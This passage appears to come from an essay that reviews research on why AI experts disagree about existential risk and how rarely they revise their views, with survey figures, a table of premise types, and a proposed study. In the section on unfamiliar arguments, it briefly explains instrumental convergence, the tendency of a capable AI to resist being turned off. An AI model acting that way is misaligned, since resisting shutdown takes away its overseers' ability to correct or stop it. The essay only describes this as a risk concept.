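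The experiment does not show that suspicion has no effect. The researchers chose participants partly for being collaborative, paid them, and moderated their discussions. Someone who thinks the other side is lying for money has little reason to spend 80 hours talking to them. Most of the suspicion was therefore removed before the experiment began, and there was no hostile group for comparison. If openly hostile experts had closed 2 percent of the gap in the same eight weeks instead of 20, suspicion would have prevented nine-tenths of the movement, even though most of the disagreement would have remained in either case.

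Small changes in belief are also not unusual among researchers who collaborate with rivals. Isch and colleagues asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34 percent said it had, 24 percent said it hadn't, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar in the last group said that both theories had "evolved a bit". The psychologists in McDiarmid's study also revised their beliefs less than they should have, even though they had hardly any reason to distrust the evidence.

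### Unfamiliar arguments

One possible obstacle to revising views is that many AI experts have never encountered the arguments they reject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Only 21 percent knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard the term. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. It is a large part of the case for expecting a capable AI to resist being turned off.

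People who knew the safety literature were less inclined to dismiss the danger. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

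The correlation could also arise because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a fellowship on AI safety, so they had probably chosen the subject because they were worried about AI.

Field also tried to change people's views by randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote about the near future of AI. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance.

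Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their views. The experiment was too small to distinguish this from a modest effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. A passage read in under five minutes also can't supply the background that Field found missing.

The forecasting project is a better test of whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains people's lack of worry. Its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and could repeat them, and their median estimate ended at 0.12 percent. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine-learning researchers don't worry, but it can't explain why these sceptics don't. If Ruth sends Colin a reading list and it doesn't change his mind, he may still have understood all of it.

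### Different premises

Another explanation is that the two sides disagree about how AI will behave. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They had several language models break each guest's reasoning into premises, including unstated ones, and compare the reasoning of optimists and pessimists. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

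On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 82 percent as reaching incompatible conclusions. They then searched each of these pairs for root disagreements, which are disagreements that would remain if the speakers settled some other point. If the two sides disagreed equally about every kind of premise, each kind would produce root disagreements in proportion to how often it appears.

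| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers mostly agree about what AI can do now and about what would be bad. They disagree about what will happen and why, and the rest of their disagreement is over definitions. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that well-behaved AI systems would help contain dangerous ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks that nobody would get a second chance after a failure.

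This fits what the forecasters said, and it counts against the idea that one side simply cares less about human life. But we can learn little from it about why LeCun and Yampolskiy hold their premises. An advocate hired to play down the risk would also talk about gradual progress and countermeasures, because admitting to being paid would persuade nobody. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they point out that what people say may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinion.

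Their method does help people work out what evidence to look for. Ruth and Colin can do little if they know only that they disagree about extinction, but if they find that the disagreement stems from whether AI will improve gradually, they can look for evidence on that. Koçak and colleagues worry that such disagreements may become conflicts of identity and value, which evidence can't settle.

### Separate circles

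Researchers may also rarely work with people who could change their minds. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in safety research, which deals with controlling advanced AI, and ethics research, which deals with fairness, accountability and present harms. They sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and linked authors who had written together.

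About 83 percent of collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stayed within one field, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to about 91 percent. Contact between the fields therefore depends heavily on a small number of people.

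These numbers measure working relationships rather than beliefs. A specialist in biased hiring software may have no reason to write a paper with someone who studies self-copying AI, even if they like and trust each other. The divide also differs from the one between Ruth and Colin because people in both fields want AI companies to show more restraint.

Still, separate circles, which resemble what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, could slow revision. Exposure to the other side can burst a bubble, and the forecasting project provided a lot of exposure with little effect. But both groups in that project found that a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trusted was among the most informative developments they considered. If each group mostly trusts people in its own circle, a new idea could spread quickly within one group and hardly reach the other. An outsider might then conclude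 that neither group listens, even though members of both readily revise their beliefs when a colleague does.

### Changing one's mind in public

Some prominent researchers have said openly that they changed their minds. Hinton used to think that AI more intelligent than people was decades away. In 2023 he said he no longer thought so, and left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio became much more worried in the same year. The abilities of new language models influenced both men, so they were responding to events more than being persuaded by the other side.

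Their statements are more credible than most because both men helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and neither had an obvious interest in calling his life's work dangerous, though warnings do attract attention, as Ng observes. But two famous cases don't show how often experts revise their views, since journalists report it when a pioneer changes his mind and don't report on the many researchers who keep the same view.

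Joint statements are harder to interpret. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to change society more slowly. The two sides have published a joint list of views they share. The list shows that they can work together without treating each other as enemies, but not that anyone changed their mind, since they may have agreed on those points before they met. Finding out would require each author's estimates from before and after.

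A person's public support for caution is a poor guide to their estimate of the risk. In May 2023, many leading figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person could sign it whether they put that risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. One sceptic in the forecasting project wrote that policy should be the same whether there was a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity, since both were too high. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so some respondents must have agreed with both.

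A speaker's position also affects how much can be inferred from their public statements. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Colin has privately become worried about AI. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he would call for caution in public if he were worried, and a 30 percent chance that he would do so if he weren't, to reassure customers and regulators. If he calls for caution, she should raise her estimate that he is worried only to 33 percent. If he stays silent, she should lower it only to about 13 percent, since he may be worried but afraid of alarming his investors.

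The forecasting project gave its participants aliases, so none of them had to explain a lower risk estimate to an employer or a higher one to shareholders. Their private estimates hardly changed, and these are better evidence of what they believed than a signed public statement or a speech.

### Measuring motives and revision together

None of these studies compares how AI experts judge their opponents' motives with how far the same experts revise their views. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded initial and final estimates, along with a general rating of the other group. Field recorded opinions before and after a reading, as well as knowledge of safety concepts. The podcast and network analyses cover neither motives nor revision. The studies therefore do not test the prediction that the most suspicious experts revise least.

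The forecasting project could be adapted to test whether imputing bad motives to opponents is related to willingness to revise. Before the calls began, each participant would privately rate how likely it is that typical members of the other side are lying, protecting an income, following a creed or making an honest mistake. Researchers would then compare these ratings with later changes in the participants' risk estimates, adjusting for each person's starting estimate. Twenty-two participants would be too few, because they would reliably reveal only a correlation of about 0.57 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.15, the size of the link between the objectivity illusion and firmer support in the blog-post study by Schwalbe and colleagues, would take about 350 participants.

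Researchers could test for causation as well as correlation by giving all participants the same argument about AI and telling a randomly chosen half something true that makes its author look less self-interested, such as that he sold his shares before writing it. A short survey like Field's could include this experiment, and it would reach people who would not agree to eight weeks of conversation with the other side.
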